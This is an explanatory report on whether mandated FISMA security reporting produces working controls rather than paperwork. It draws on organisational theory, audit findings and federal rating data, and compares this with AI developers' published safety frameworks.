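# Does mandated safety-framework reporting produce real controls? Evidence from federal information security and its use for AI

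## How federal security reporting works, and what AI safety frameworks share with it

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required every US executive branch agency to run a programme to protect its computer systems and to report on it each year. Congress largely replaced it with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, and "FISMA" now refers to the 2014 act and the parts of the 2002 act still in force. New laws, including California's and New York's, place a comparable duty on large developers of the most capable AI systems, requiring them to publish a safety framework and report on it.

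Federal agencies have filed security reports for more than twenty years, so their record offers evidence on whether organisations that must describe their safeguards end up with safeguards that work or only with good descriptions. The AI laws leave that question open. In both federal security and AI safety, the basic unit is the control, a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. Examples include encryption, limits on who may open a file, and monitoring of what an AI system does.

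### Who does what under FISMA

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the security standards and the catalogue of controls. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, oversees the agencies and issues the reporting instructions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, takes in incident reports, supplies monitoring tools and issues binding operational directives, which order civilian agencies to take specific security actions. The directives are compulsory, but Homeland Security's own auditors found that CISA has no legal power to enforce them, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements*.

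Each agency's chief information officer reports on its security programme. The agency's inspector general, an independent auditor, evaluates the programme every year and decides whether it is effective; an agency without an inspector general uses an outside auditor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, periodically reviews information security across the government, as in *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024).

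### One system, from risk category to signature

NIST divides the work of securing an agency's system, such as a database of benefits claims, into seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. Inspectors general look for a procedure that covers all seven under CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), a marking scheme that OMB and the inspectors general's council developed.

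After the preparation, the agency categorises the database by rating how much damage would follow if outsiders read the claims, if someone altered them, and if the system went down. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest decides how demanding the agency's starting set of controls must be. Staff then select controls from NIST's catalogue, adapt them to the system, put them in place and describe them in a security plan.

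Assessors then check the controls. Under NIST's guidance, they can examine documents, interview staff, or test the control itself. The mix of methods matters because an assessor who only reads documents and interviews staff can finish without learning whether the control works. Any faults the assessor finds go into a list of planned repairs with dates.

The plan, the assessment and the repair list then go to a senior agency official, who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, signs an authorisation to operate. The signature records that a named person has accepted known security weaknesses, often before the repairs are finished. It does not certify that the system is secure.

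The official may also accept a substitute for a required control. *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements*, by then OMB director Young (2025), gives the example of networked devices, such as building sensors, that cannot support multi-factor login (which requires more than a password, such as a smart card). The system's owner should then reduce the same risk by other means, and the official must document the reason for the exception, the size of the risk, the response to it and how the agency will monitor it.

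Older literature calls this procedure "certification and accreditation". Certification was the assessment of the controls, and accreditation was the official's decision to let the system run. NIST dropped both terms in 2010, when it adopted six steps, from categorise to monitor, and put more emphasis on monitoring after the official signs. It added a seventh step, prepare, in 2018. Officials still have to sign, and auditors still check that they have. The inspector general for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lowered the agency to the second-lowest rating partly because it had failed to maintain its authorisations, according to GRIP's *Fed OIG downgrades CFPB cybersecurity assessment to second-lowest level*. A lapsed authorisation is a failing because no official has recently accepted responsibility for the risk, but it does not show whether any control on the system has stopped working.

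### The reporting year

For fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, Young asked the chief information officers for figures in January, April and August. The inspectors general had to submit their ratings by 1 August. That deadline used to be in October, but OMB made it earlier a few years before because an agency might otherwise wait two years or more for money to fix the problems the auditor had found. The full annual package was due on 31 October. Agencies also send their annual reports to committees of Congress and to GAO.

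The package includes a letter, which the head of the agency must sign, that assesses whether the agency's security policies and practices are adequate and effective, gives the number of incidents, and describes each major one. For each major incident, the letter must also state whether the affected system complied with the security requirements at the time. This information helps show whether compliance protects systems, since most of the reporting records compliance and harm separately.

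CISA collects information about agencies' security in two ways that do not depend on the agencies' own accounts. First, monitoring tools inside agency networks send data directly to CISA. In fiscal 2025, CISA was to start comparing the tools' count of computers running intrusion-detection software with the count that agencies enter by hand. Young presents this comparison as a way to improve the automated data and reduce manual work, but it would also expose an agency that overstated its coverage. Second, CISA continuously scans civilian agencies' internet-facing systems for weaknesses, without asking permission. Agencies must supply a list of their addresses twice a year, but CISA may also scan systems that are not on the list.

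The cycle has lately run on old instructions. In September 2026 OMB had still not issued guidance covering fiscal 2026, as GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026) records. The audits went ahead regardless: Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) applies the metrics of April 2025. (OIG stands for office of inspector general.)

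### The five maturity levels

Inspectors general grade an agency on 25 metrics, 20 of which recur every year. Each metric has five levels. The table gives each level's general meaning and its slightly shortened wording for one metric, multi-factor login for ordinary users.

| Level | General meaning | Multi-factor login |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | No formal policies; staff react to events | No plan for strong login |
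| 2. Defined | Policies exist in documents, but practice is inconsistent | A plan exists, and the agency has assessed the risks |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Practice follows policy, but measures of effectiveness are lacking | Strong login is in place in line with federal targets |
| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency collects measures of effectiveness and acts on them | All ordinary users log in this way to the applicable systems |
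| 5. Optimised | Policies are routine and change with the threats | One sign-on system covers the agency and reports in near real time |

OMB treats security as effective from level 4, probably because that is the level at which, by definition, an agency has begun to measure whether its policies help. At level 3 it follows those policies but cannot tell whether they work. Even at level 4, an agency can measure diligently and get bad results. The login metric has a different weakness, because its level 4 requires complete coverage but no test in which someone tries to get past the login.

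The inspector general's judgement fills part of that gap. CISA encourages auditors to consider the results of simulated attacks, the year's incidents and the agency's progress on earlier recommendations, and to give more weight to a weak control's practical effect than to its existence. Auditors need not round the average scores, and they may call a programme effective below level 4 if that fits the agency's risks. In the worked example in CISA's instructions, an area averaging 3.6 is rated "effective" and another averaging 3.4 is not. Actual ratings vary widely. EPA OIG (2026) placed the Environmental Protection Agency at level 4, while OPM OIG (2025) placed the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the government's human resources, at level 2.

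### What an AI safety framework is, and how far the comparison goes

An AI safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Frameworks typically list a few dangers, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks, and describe how capable a model would have to be to make each one serious. They also describe how the developer will test for that level of capability and which controls it will apply if a model reaches it. These controls may include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of use, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Most frameworks also describe who in the company decides whether to deploy a model.

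Much of this matches the process for the benefits database. A capability threshold corresponds to a risk category, the developer's tests resemble the assessment, and the decision to release a model resembles the authorisation to operate. The most important similarity is that the regulated body describes its own controls, does or commissions most of the assessment, and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Under FISMA, inspectors general, GAO and CISA's scans provide a check on those judgements. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but they cannot see how well a company protects its weights or what it does with unreleased models.

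The comparison is weaker in other respects. Federal agencies have no competitors. An AI company that postpones a model may lose customers to a rival, not just disappoint them as an agency would, so it has a stronger reason to judge its own controls leniently. But the company may also have more money and technical talent than a small agency with ageing software, which could make it easier to act once it decides to.

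Federal security controls are also better understood than controls on AI models. Engineers have used encryption and multi-factor login for decades and know fairly well what each does and how it fails. AI controls are new, and no equivalent of NIST's catalogue has a long record of use. An agency that installs a standard control properly can reasonably expect some protection, but a developer can follow its framework exactly and still find that the control doesn't work, so direct testing is more important for AI than for agencies. Evidence from FISMA is therefore likely to be most useful for understanding how organisations respond to a reporting duty, and least useful for judging whether a particular AI control works.

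### Four questions about any control

People on all sides use the word "effective" loosely, so it helps to split the matter into four questions:

1. Is the control written, that is, does it exist in a document?
2. Does it operate where the document says it does?
3. Does it work when someone tests it?
4. Does it reduce harm?

A control that satisfies the second question is an operating control, and one that also satisfies the third is an effective control. NIST's definition of control effectiveness, which CISA reproduces, roughly covers these two questions. Under that definition, a control is effective to the extent that it is implemented correctly, operates as intended, and produces the desired outcome with respect to the system's security requirements. The definition does not cover the fourth question, because a system can meet its requirements and still be harmed.

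A control can exist in writing without operating in practice. One of CISA's directives required civilian agencies to adopt a set of safeguards for their cloud services, including multi-factor login, by 20 June 2025. Auditors found that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline, according to ExecutiveGov. That figure covers the whole set of safeguards, so it does not show how many agencies lacked multi-factor login.

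Suppose an agency has turned on two-factor login for everyone, using a code sent to the user's phone as the second factor. A tester builds a copy of the login page and emails staff a link to it. When an employee enters a password and code, the fake page passes both to the real site within seconds, and the tester gains access. The control is in operation, but it doesn't stop this attack. Federal metrics therefore specify "phishing-resistant" methods, such as smart cards and security keys, which produce a cryptographic response that an impostor's site cannot use.

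Finally, even if the agency issues such keys and the testers give up, an attacker may still cause harm by another route. GAO recounts that in June 2023 an attacker based in China exploited a flaw in Microsoft's cloud software that allowed it to impersonate users and reach email at the Departments of State and Commerce. An intruder who can do that doesn't need to defeat the login. The login may still have kept out others, but finding out would require comparing break-ins with and without it, and the federal incident figures are a poor basis for that. Civilian agencies reported 30,659 incidents in fiscal 2022, and the largest category by method of attack was "other/unknown". Better detection can also raise the count while security improves.

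*Ceremonial compliance* means meeting a requirement in documents and procedures while practice, or its result, stays the same. Examples are an agency that has a login policy but no login, and one that runs a login that stops no one, if it adopted the login to satisfy the rule. Neither case requires bad faith, because the people who fill in the forms may well believe in them. Scholars of organisations use the term *decoupling* for the underlying gap between policy and practice, or between practice and its purpose.

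Officials have made the same complaint. In January 2026 OMB withdrew a rule that required agencies to collect signed security declarations from software suppliers, saying it had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). This is one administration's judgment of its predecessor's policy. Supporting it would require evidence that suppliers signed the declarations but left their software as insecure as before.

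## Why required reports might change practice, or only paperwork

OMB's complaint about supplier declarations is similar to one that sociologists have made about formal procedures since the 1970s. They argue that organisations often adopt rules to look responsible, and that most of the people involved act in good faith. Some scholars of regulation are more hopeful about requirements to plan and report, because companies know things about their own risks that a regulator cannot easily find out. Both sides think it matters greatly whether anyone can check the work itself.

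### Procedures as ceremony

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) doubted the usual explanation for departments, policies and written procedures, which is that they coordinate work. Researchers kept finding rules that staff broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything. If formal structure so often fails to coordinate work, something else must explain why organizations have so much of it.

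Meyer and Rowan argue that people come to regard certain structures as the proper way to pursue a goal, and that professions, public opinion and the law push organisations to adopt them. They call these beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without asking what the structures achieve. Such a structure may work, but even if it doesn't, an organisation that adopts it gains legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival. An organisation without it looks negligent. One of their examples is the no-smoking sign, which helps protect a company against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

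General rules rarely suit every case, and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation that enforced all of them would disrupt its own work, and one that inspected itself closely would produce a public record of its failures. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations avoid both outcomes by decoupling, which means keeping the formal procedures while letting staff settle practical matters informally and making inspection light or ceremonial. They argue that organisations also prefer goals that are hard to fail. Hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients and try to ignore data on how many they cure. Accrediting bodies and government agencies cooperate because they find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect.

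Suppose the security plan for a benefits database requires a manager to review access to the claims every quarter. A thorough review would take days, and removing the wrong person would delay payments. So the manager approves a list of 400 names in ten minutes, and when someone is found to have too much access, a colleague quietly fixes it. The plan, the approval and the auditor's file are consistent, but they bear little relation to who can actually read the claims.

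Meyer and Rowan expected this pattern mainly where output is hard to appraise, and they named government bureaucracies among their examples. The pattern is harder for carmakers to sustain, because customers and governments can inspect each car. Security falls between the two. A year without a known break-in is weak evidence of security, because the agency may have been lucky or missed one, but a tester can try to get past a login. Such tests are a reason to doubt one of the paper's stronger claims, that the technical properties of an output are socially defined and cannot be discovered empirically.

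The paper illustrates its theory with examples but does not measure how common decoupling is. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who believe in an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to keep it running, and they did not conclude that ceremony makes organisations worse overall. Later research suggests that decoupling has more than one cause. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes arose without anyone planning it.

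### Vague laws and audits of the checking system

Organisations have more room for ceremonial compliance when legislators leave a law's central term undefined. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this point from American civil rights law. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), a study of personnel practices at 52 organisations, she found that the mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and she linked this change to the spread of due process at work.

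Edelman's 1992 article examined how employers responded to an unclear law. Congress had prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance, according to *110*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations on her work. Employers responded in many ways and, in the podcast's summary of her findings, the responses that succeeded in showing effort symbolically gained acceptance and other employers copied them. Edelman later wrote of the "endogeneity" of legal regulation, meaning that organisations subject to a law help determine what it requires.

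Her argument implies that a measure's popularity is no evidence that it works. A measure that spreads because it shows effort may still do some good. The process should have less influence in federal security, where NIST's catalogue describes the controls in some detail, than in AI safety, where developers have been writing the first descriptions themselves.

Auditing is one remedy for ceremony, but it can become ceremonial too. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits joined the financial kind. Power attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control. His central worry is that auditors can rarely examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its system for controlling itself, checking whether a policy exists,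 whether a manager reviewed it, and whether someone kept a record. Organisations then learn to produce what an auditor can check, and can pass an audit without anyone having looked at the work. FISMA's level 4 has the same weakness, since an inspector general can confirm from records that an agency measures its security without learning whether an attacker could get in.

Auditing also takes time from other work. In an essay for *Times Higher Education*, Power mentioned a colleague at the London School of Economics who was to spend the summer of 1996 reading documentation from a national assessment of university research instead of doing research. One anecdote cannot show that audits take more time than they are worth. Critics have also pressed Power to explain how the effects he described persist and change. Power (2024) replied in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* with a model in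 which producing an audit trail itself shapes the organisation.

### Two kinds of gap

The access review and the clean audit fail in different ways. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In *policy–practice decoupling*, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out, so the control is written but not operating. In *means–ends decoupling*, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy has little connection with the goal, so the control operates without being effective, as with the login that a fake page can defeat.

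Bromley and Powell start from growing demands for accountability and transparency, which press organisations to bring their practices into line with their policies. This pressure should narrow the first gap, between policy and practice, because an inspector can check on a visit whether the login is on. It may not narrow the second, between practice and results, and could even make that gap harder to notice, since everyone can point to a control that staff run conscientiously every day. A reporting law could therefore change what people do without making anything safer.

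Means–ends decoupling is also harder to prove. The investigator has to know the policy's goal and measure whether the policy achieved it, which in security requires an attempted attack or a record of harm.

### The case for making organisations plan

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) describe three ways to regulate companies. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular chimney filter, which works when companies are similar and their methods change slowly. It can instead set a result, such as an emissions limit, and let each company find the cheapest way to meet it, but then it must be able to measure the result. Where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure, both options are weak, but the regulator can still require each company to analyse its own risks and write a plan for dealing with them. Coglianese and Lazer call this third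 approach management-based regulation.

They argue that companies know their own equipment, staff and processes in more detail than any visiting inspector can, but often don't use that knowledge for public purposes. Looking for risks costs money, and the private gain may not cover it. A duty to plan forces companies to look, and they may then find improvements that benefit both themselves and the public. Managers may also be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves.

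American food regulators adopted this approach in the 1990s because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses. A meat or fish processor must map its production line, identify the points where contamination could get in and be stopped, set a limit for each point, such as a temperature, and record whether it stays within the limit. Massachusetts went less far with toxic chemicals, requiring companies to write plans for using less of them but not to carry out the plans, which it kept confidential. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, although the companies were describing their own conduct and a single small project was enough to count.

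AI development fits the conditions well. Models and methods change within months, the worst harms are rare and hard to measure in advance, and developers know far more about their systems than any government. If regulators cannot yet write good technical rules, requiring developers to plan may be their best option.

Coglianese and Lazer are clear that required planning can fail. A company compares the cost of planning, the expected gain or loss from what it finds, and the expected penalties for not planning or not acting. In one of their examples, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance of discovering a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the company to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, the expected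 gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000 and the company is better off not planning.

A penalty can reverse that choice if it is large and likely enough. Suppose planning itself costs $50,000. The company then expects to lose $150,000 by planning, so the expected penalty for not planning has to be more than that. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $1.5 million. Coglianese and Lazer think the regulator in most cases has to make companies both plan and carry out their plans. Otherwise companies may treat planning as a "paper exercise" or write plans that minimise their own costs.

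Inspectors in the early food programmes had trouble checking companies' safety plans. Federal inspectors visited fish processors once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line they had chosen was not running, so they could only read paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still violated them. Meat and poultry plants had inspectors present continuously, but those inspectors generally lacked the expertise to judge whether a plan was good. The approach also has a basic weakness, because the hazards that only the company can see are the ones it can most easily leave out of its plan.

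In *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen propose that local bodies set their own environmental targets and report in detail on their performance. Regulators would pool the reports and use them to periodically revise the minimum standards for everyone. A weak first round of reports would then matter less, because the standards would improve with experience. The proposal depends on reports of actual performance, since descriptions of procedures alone would show regulators which procedures are common but not which ones work.

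### Inventories, names and statements

A report might also change behaviour in a simpler way, even if the plan in it is poor. To file one, an organisation has to find out what systems it has. Security staff can't repair a server they don't know about, and an agency that must list its internet addresses twice a year has to look for them.

A report can also make a named official responsible for a risk. The official who signs an authorisation to operate knows that the inspector general will question them if the system fails. Economic theory gives some support to this practice. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers and found that each task should be the responsibility of only one worker.

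Finally, a public report makes statements that others can check. If a company states that it encrypts its model weights, a court, an auditor or a former employee can compare that statement with the facts, whereas a company that has said nothing about its safeguards has broken no promise when they fail. The effect depends on how specific the statement is, whether anyone can find out that it is false, and whether there are consequences if it is. A statement such as "we take appropriate measures" is almost impossible to disprove. Coglianese and Lazer mention three supports: punishment for falsifying data, protection for whistleblowers, and independent measurement of some of the figures.

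Each of these arguments has a counterargument. The person who signs may learn to collect documents that spread the blame. Lawyers may remove every sentence specific enough to be wrong. Meyer and Rowan observed that formal analyses help managers show, after a failure, that they followed prudent procedures. A safety framework could serve the same purpose. Whether a signed statement commits the signer or only protects them from blame probably depends on how easily outsiders can check it.

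### Where a hundred hours go

Writing reports takes time from the work they describe. Holmstrom and Milgrom use teachers' pay to illustrate the problem. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores argue that teachers will neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker who can move attention freely between tasks compares what one more hour earns in each, and spends no time on the unmeasured task if pay depends only on the measured one.

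Suppose an organisation has 100 hours to spend on security and wants to maximise a score. The score stands for whatever its managers care about, such as a good rating, next year's budget or an absence of criticism. Writing documents earns 3 points an hour. Hardening, work such as fixing flaws and closing unused accounts, earns 1 point an hour, although it is the only work that reduces risk.

If the organisation spends *d* hours on documents, its score is 3*d* + (100 − *d*) = 100 + 2*d*. Each hour moved from hardening to documents adds 2 points, so it spends all 100 hours on documents, scores 300 and reduces no risk. A more conscientious organisation that divides its time equally scores 200 and looks worse.

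Now testers begin to simulate attacks, and their results raise the value of an hour of hardening to 4 points. The score becomes 3*d* + 4(100 − *d*), or 400 − *d*. Each hour spent on documents lowers the score by one point, so the best choice is to spend all 100 hours on hardening.

| Hours on documents | Hours on hardening | Score without testing | Score with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
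| 50 | 50 | 200 | 350 |
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The scoring is the only difference between the two cases, since the managers' values stay the same. The switch is abrupt because every hour in the example is equally productive. In a real organisation, the first hours spent on a task are usually more productive than the last, so effort would shift more gradually.

Besides testing, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by cutting the reward for competing tasks. Here, a document score below 1 point an hour would also make hardening the better choice. When nobody can measure the important task, they argue, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no reward for measured performance, because people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. An organisation that isn't scored might spend 80 hours on hardening because its managers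 asked for it. In that case, introducing a score for documents would increase risk.

Documents can also make hardening more productive. Suppose that 20 hours of documentation produce an inventory, and that without it staff waste half their hardening time on the wrong machines. Testers award 4 points for each useful hour of hardening. If the organisation spends all 100 hours on hardening without an inventory, only 50 are useful and it earns 200 points. If it spends 20 hours on documents and 80 on hardening, it earns 60 points for the documents and 320 for the hardening. That total of 380 is the highest possible. At the old rate of 1 point for hardening, the organisation would still spend all 100 hours on documents.

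Tests have a version of the same problem, because an organisation that knows what the testers will try can strengthen its defences against that and neglect the rest. It can also cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

### What each theory predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about what investigators should find.

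| Theory | What should appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony | Documents look alike while practice varies; scores rise and test results do not | The first outside tests find controls working as the documents describe |
| Vague law | Organisations copy one another's visible measures, and regulators accept them as compliance | Regulators reject popular measures that fail tests |
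| Audits of the checking system | Direct checks reveal gaps in organisations with clean audits | Good audit ratings predict good test results |
| Means–ends decoupling | Staff run the controls as described, but attacks still succeed and harm does not fall | Fuller implementation brings fewer successful attacks |
| Management-based regulation | Organisations find and fix risks unknown to the regulator; effects are larger where checks and sanctions are credible | Plans leave out hazards that staff knew about, even under strict enforcement |
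| Multitask incentives | Effort moves when the scoring changes; tested controls improve and untested ones may slip | Effort stays where it was after testing begins to count |

Rising scores are consistent with both theories, because an agency should score higher whether it improves its security or only its paperwork. A gap found by an outside check is stronger evidence, but the gap might have been wider without a duty to report.

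The most useful comparison follows the same organisations under two duties, one that outsiders verify and enforce and one for which the organisations report their own compliance. If practice improves much more under the first, that would support both the multitask model and the case for management-based regulation. However, the checking alone could explain the difference. Measuring what the report adds would require comparing organisations that face the same tests and penalties, when only some of them have to file a report.

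## Twenty years of federal security ratings, and what officials say of them

No such comparison exists for FISMA, because the act has covered every executive agency since 2002. Investigators instead have two decades of ratings and the opinions of the officials who give and receive them. This evidence cannot settle whether the reporting requirement made agencies safer, but it helps show how weak the link between good ratings and tested controls can be.

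### From letter grades to inspectors' verdicts

In the 2000s the best-known ratings came from the House Government Reform Committee, which turned agencies' annual security reports into letter grades. The government as a whole got an F in 2002, the year Congress passed the act, and a C for 2007. The committee relied on what agencies and inspectors general reported, so an agency could raise its grade by documenting more as well as by improving its security.

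By fiscal 2012 most of the required formal processes existed. GAO's *Federal Information Security* (2013) counted how many of 24 major agencies had fully put in place each part of the programme that the act requires. Twenty-two had a training programme, 20 had one for responding to incidents and 19 had one for repairing known weaknesses. Yet 23 of the 24 had weaknesses in the controls that limit or detect access to their computers. Only ten had fully documented their policies, which doesn't fit a simple account of ceremonial compliance, in which agencies finish the documents first and practice lags behind.

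For later years, GAO collected the inspectors general's ratings of 23 large civilian agencies as effective or not effective. It left out the Defense Department because that department classifies its results. From fiscal 2017 to 2022, inspectors general never rated more than eight of the 23 agencies effective in any one year. They rated five effective in 2021 and eight in 2022, when the additions were Homeland Security, Education and Justice.

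The rise from five to eight is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the metrics changed between the two years. In fiscal 2022 inspectors general moved to a multi-year cycle of metrics, as CISA notes, and OMB told them to judge only a core set that year. Inspectors general also score each agency from 1 to 5 on broad functions such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. The average of all the scores in GAO's tables was 3.05 in 2021 and 3.16 in 2022. Veterans Affairs got the same scores in both years, and Labor's fell.

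The White House published much more favorable ratings for part of this period. It rated 33 agencies as "managing risk" in fiscal 2017, 62 in 2018 and 72 in 2019, according to PubKGroup's *Government’s Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board*. These ratings covered many more agencies than GAO's 23 and applied a different standard, so they don't contradict the inspectors general. But someone who read only the White House figures would have thought agencies were fixing the problem quickly, in years when most large agencies were failing their independent evaluations.

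Four inspectors general published audits for fiscal 2025 between March and July 2026, and the results show little change. HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance* (2026) reports that outside auditors rated the department's programme not effective for the sixth year in a row. The auditors put the core metrics, which inspectors general must check every year, at level 3, and the supplemental metrics, which must be checked only every second year, at level 1. This gap is consistent with agencies putting more effort into what is checked more often, but it would also appear if the supplemental metrics were harder to meet.

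The Small Business Administration (SBA) missed OMB's target in nine of ten areas, and its ratings fell in three of those nine, including access management, according to SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* (2026). It reached level 5 in the tenth area, incident response. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) received 19 recommendations, 17 of them carried over from earlier years in the same or modified form, according to VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

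The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did best of the four. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) rated it level 4 overall, and EPA OIG's audit of the same title (2025) gave it the same rating for the year before.

### The same scores with opposite verdicts

EPA's inspector general used the discretion to accept a lower level and rated the agency effective before it reached level 4. GAO's tables include these scores and verdicts for fiscal 2021.

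| Agency | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| Department of Education | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Not effective |
| Department of Labor | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| General Services Administration | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Effective |

Education had the same scores as EPA, but EPA was rated "effective" and Education was rated not effective. Labor, Energy, Justice, the Interior and the Treasury were also rated not effective, although each scored at least as well as EPA on every function and better on one or more. Labor scored higher than EPA on two functions and the same on the other three. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, received the same "effective" rating as EPA but scored two levels higher on four of the five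 functions.

EPA's inspector general broke no rule. It is also sensible to give inspectors general discretion, since an agency with little sensitive data doesn't need the same defences as one that holds the public's tax returns. The ratings are also less inconsistent than these examples suggest. A rule that counts an agency as effective if it reaches level 4 on at least three of the five functions reproduces every verdict in GAO's tables for 2021 and 2022 except EPA's. Applying that rule to EPA would cut the number of effective agencies to four in 2021 and seven in 2022, which hardly changes the overall result.

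A bigger problem is that the verdict shows only whether an agency is above or below a line. A small improvement that crosses the line changes the verdict, while an improvement from level 2 to level 3 in every area does not. GAO recommended in March 2022 that OMB develop a more precise overall scale, because the inspectors' discretion had made ratings hard to compare across the government.

OMB refused the recommendation. Its director wrote in December 2023 that the existing scale is precise enough and leaves room for context, and that OMB had no plans for a new one. GAO replied that it had asked OMB to change only the binary rating that inspectors general derive from the five levels, not the levels themselves. The director's letter does not seem to address that request.

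### 5,959 signatures and 318 attacks

Chief information officers report separately on individual controls, and their figures for fiscal 2022 allow a more direct comparison of paperwork with testing. Of the 6,218 systems at the 23 civilian agencies, 5,959, or about 95%, had a signed authorisation to operate. About 20% had received automated ground truth testing, which checks directly whether controls work. Only 318, or 5%, had gone through an exercise by a red team, a group that imitates a real attacker. Ten of the agencies had no red team.

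For the great majority of systems, agencies reported no simulated attack, so officials accepted the risk on weaker kinds of evidence. That doesn't prove the untested controls were bad. Red teams are expensive, and one exercise against an agency's main network can test defences that dozens of systems share. Assessors may also have tested some of a system's controls before the official signed.

The metrics may be part of the reason. Fifteen of 24 information officers' offices told GAO that the metrics on ground truth testing set no target. One office said the numbers show what is or isn't happening, but not what counts as good performance. An agency can expect a finding from its auditor if it lets an authorisation lapse, but it misses no target if it tests only 5% of its systems. The multitask model would predict roughly this pattern, although a shortage of skilled testers could explain it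 equally well.

Agencies also reported on controls in operation, saying that 85% of their systems used multi-factor login and 79% encrypted stored data. Such figures depend heavily on the unit of counting, as one information officer's staff showed GAO with an example, though they look more informative than a count of signatures.

Suppose an agency has ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their stored data. The tenth has 100,000 devices that hold sensitive data, and none of them encrypts it. Because the metric counts systems, the agency can truthfully report that 90% of its systems use encryption, even though only 9 of its 100,009 devices do, or about one in 11,000.

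A second agency with identical equipment that encrypts the 100,000 devices but not the nine servers would report 10% and rank far below the first, despite having protected more than 99.9% of its devices. The metric also rewards the easiest work, since encrypting one server raises the score as much as encrypting all 100,000 devices. Counting devices would be better, but a good measure would also have to weigh the data, because one server can hold more sensitive records than thousands of laptops.

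In a real case of the same kind, VA OIG reported that VA had assigned roughly 95% of its network to a known system, but many of the remaining components were servers that provided significant or critical services.

A high maturity level can also hide a failed control. For fiscal 2025, EPA OIG tested the tool that should stop EPA staff from emailing personal data to outsiders. The auditors sent four emails containing made-up personal data from an EPA address to a private one, with advance notice and with EPA personnel watching. The tool blocked one, in which the fake Social Security and credit card numbers were a single repeated digit. It let the other three through, including one that carried some of the same data in an attachment.

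EPA staff said nobody had set up the tool to recognise the kinds of data in the tests. The tool's vendor said it catches a number only if a keyword such as "SSN" appears in the email. EPA trusted that the tool worked and did not regularly check it. EPA OIG still rated the data protection metric, under which it recorded the test, at level 4.

Four emails are too few to estimate how often the tool fails, and the same review found that EPA's protections for stored data were working, which may partly explain the generous rating. But level 4 should mean that an agency measures whether its controls work and acts on the results, and EPA was not measuring whether this one worked. With four emails, the auditors found a fault that the agency's own programme had missed, but the rating stayed the same.

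### Why incident counts don't settle the matter

Incident counts are a simpler measure than the ratings, but they include only the incidents that agencies notice. According to GAO, agencies reported 35,277 security incidents in fiscal 2017, 28,581 in 2019 and 30,659 in 2022. The fiscal 2023 total was 32,211, up 9.9% from the previous year, according to ExecutiveGov's *Latest FISMA Report Shows Increase in Cyber Incident Reports in FY 2023*.

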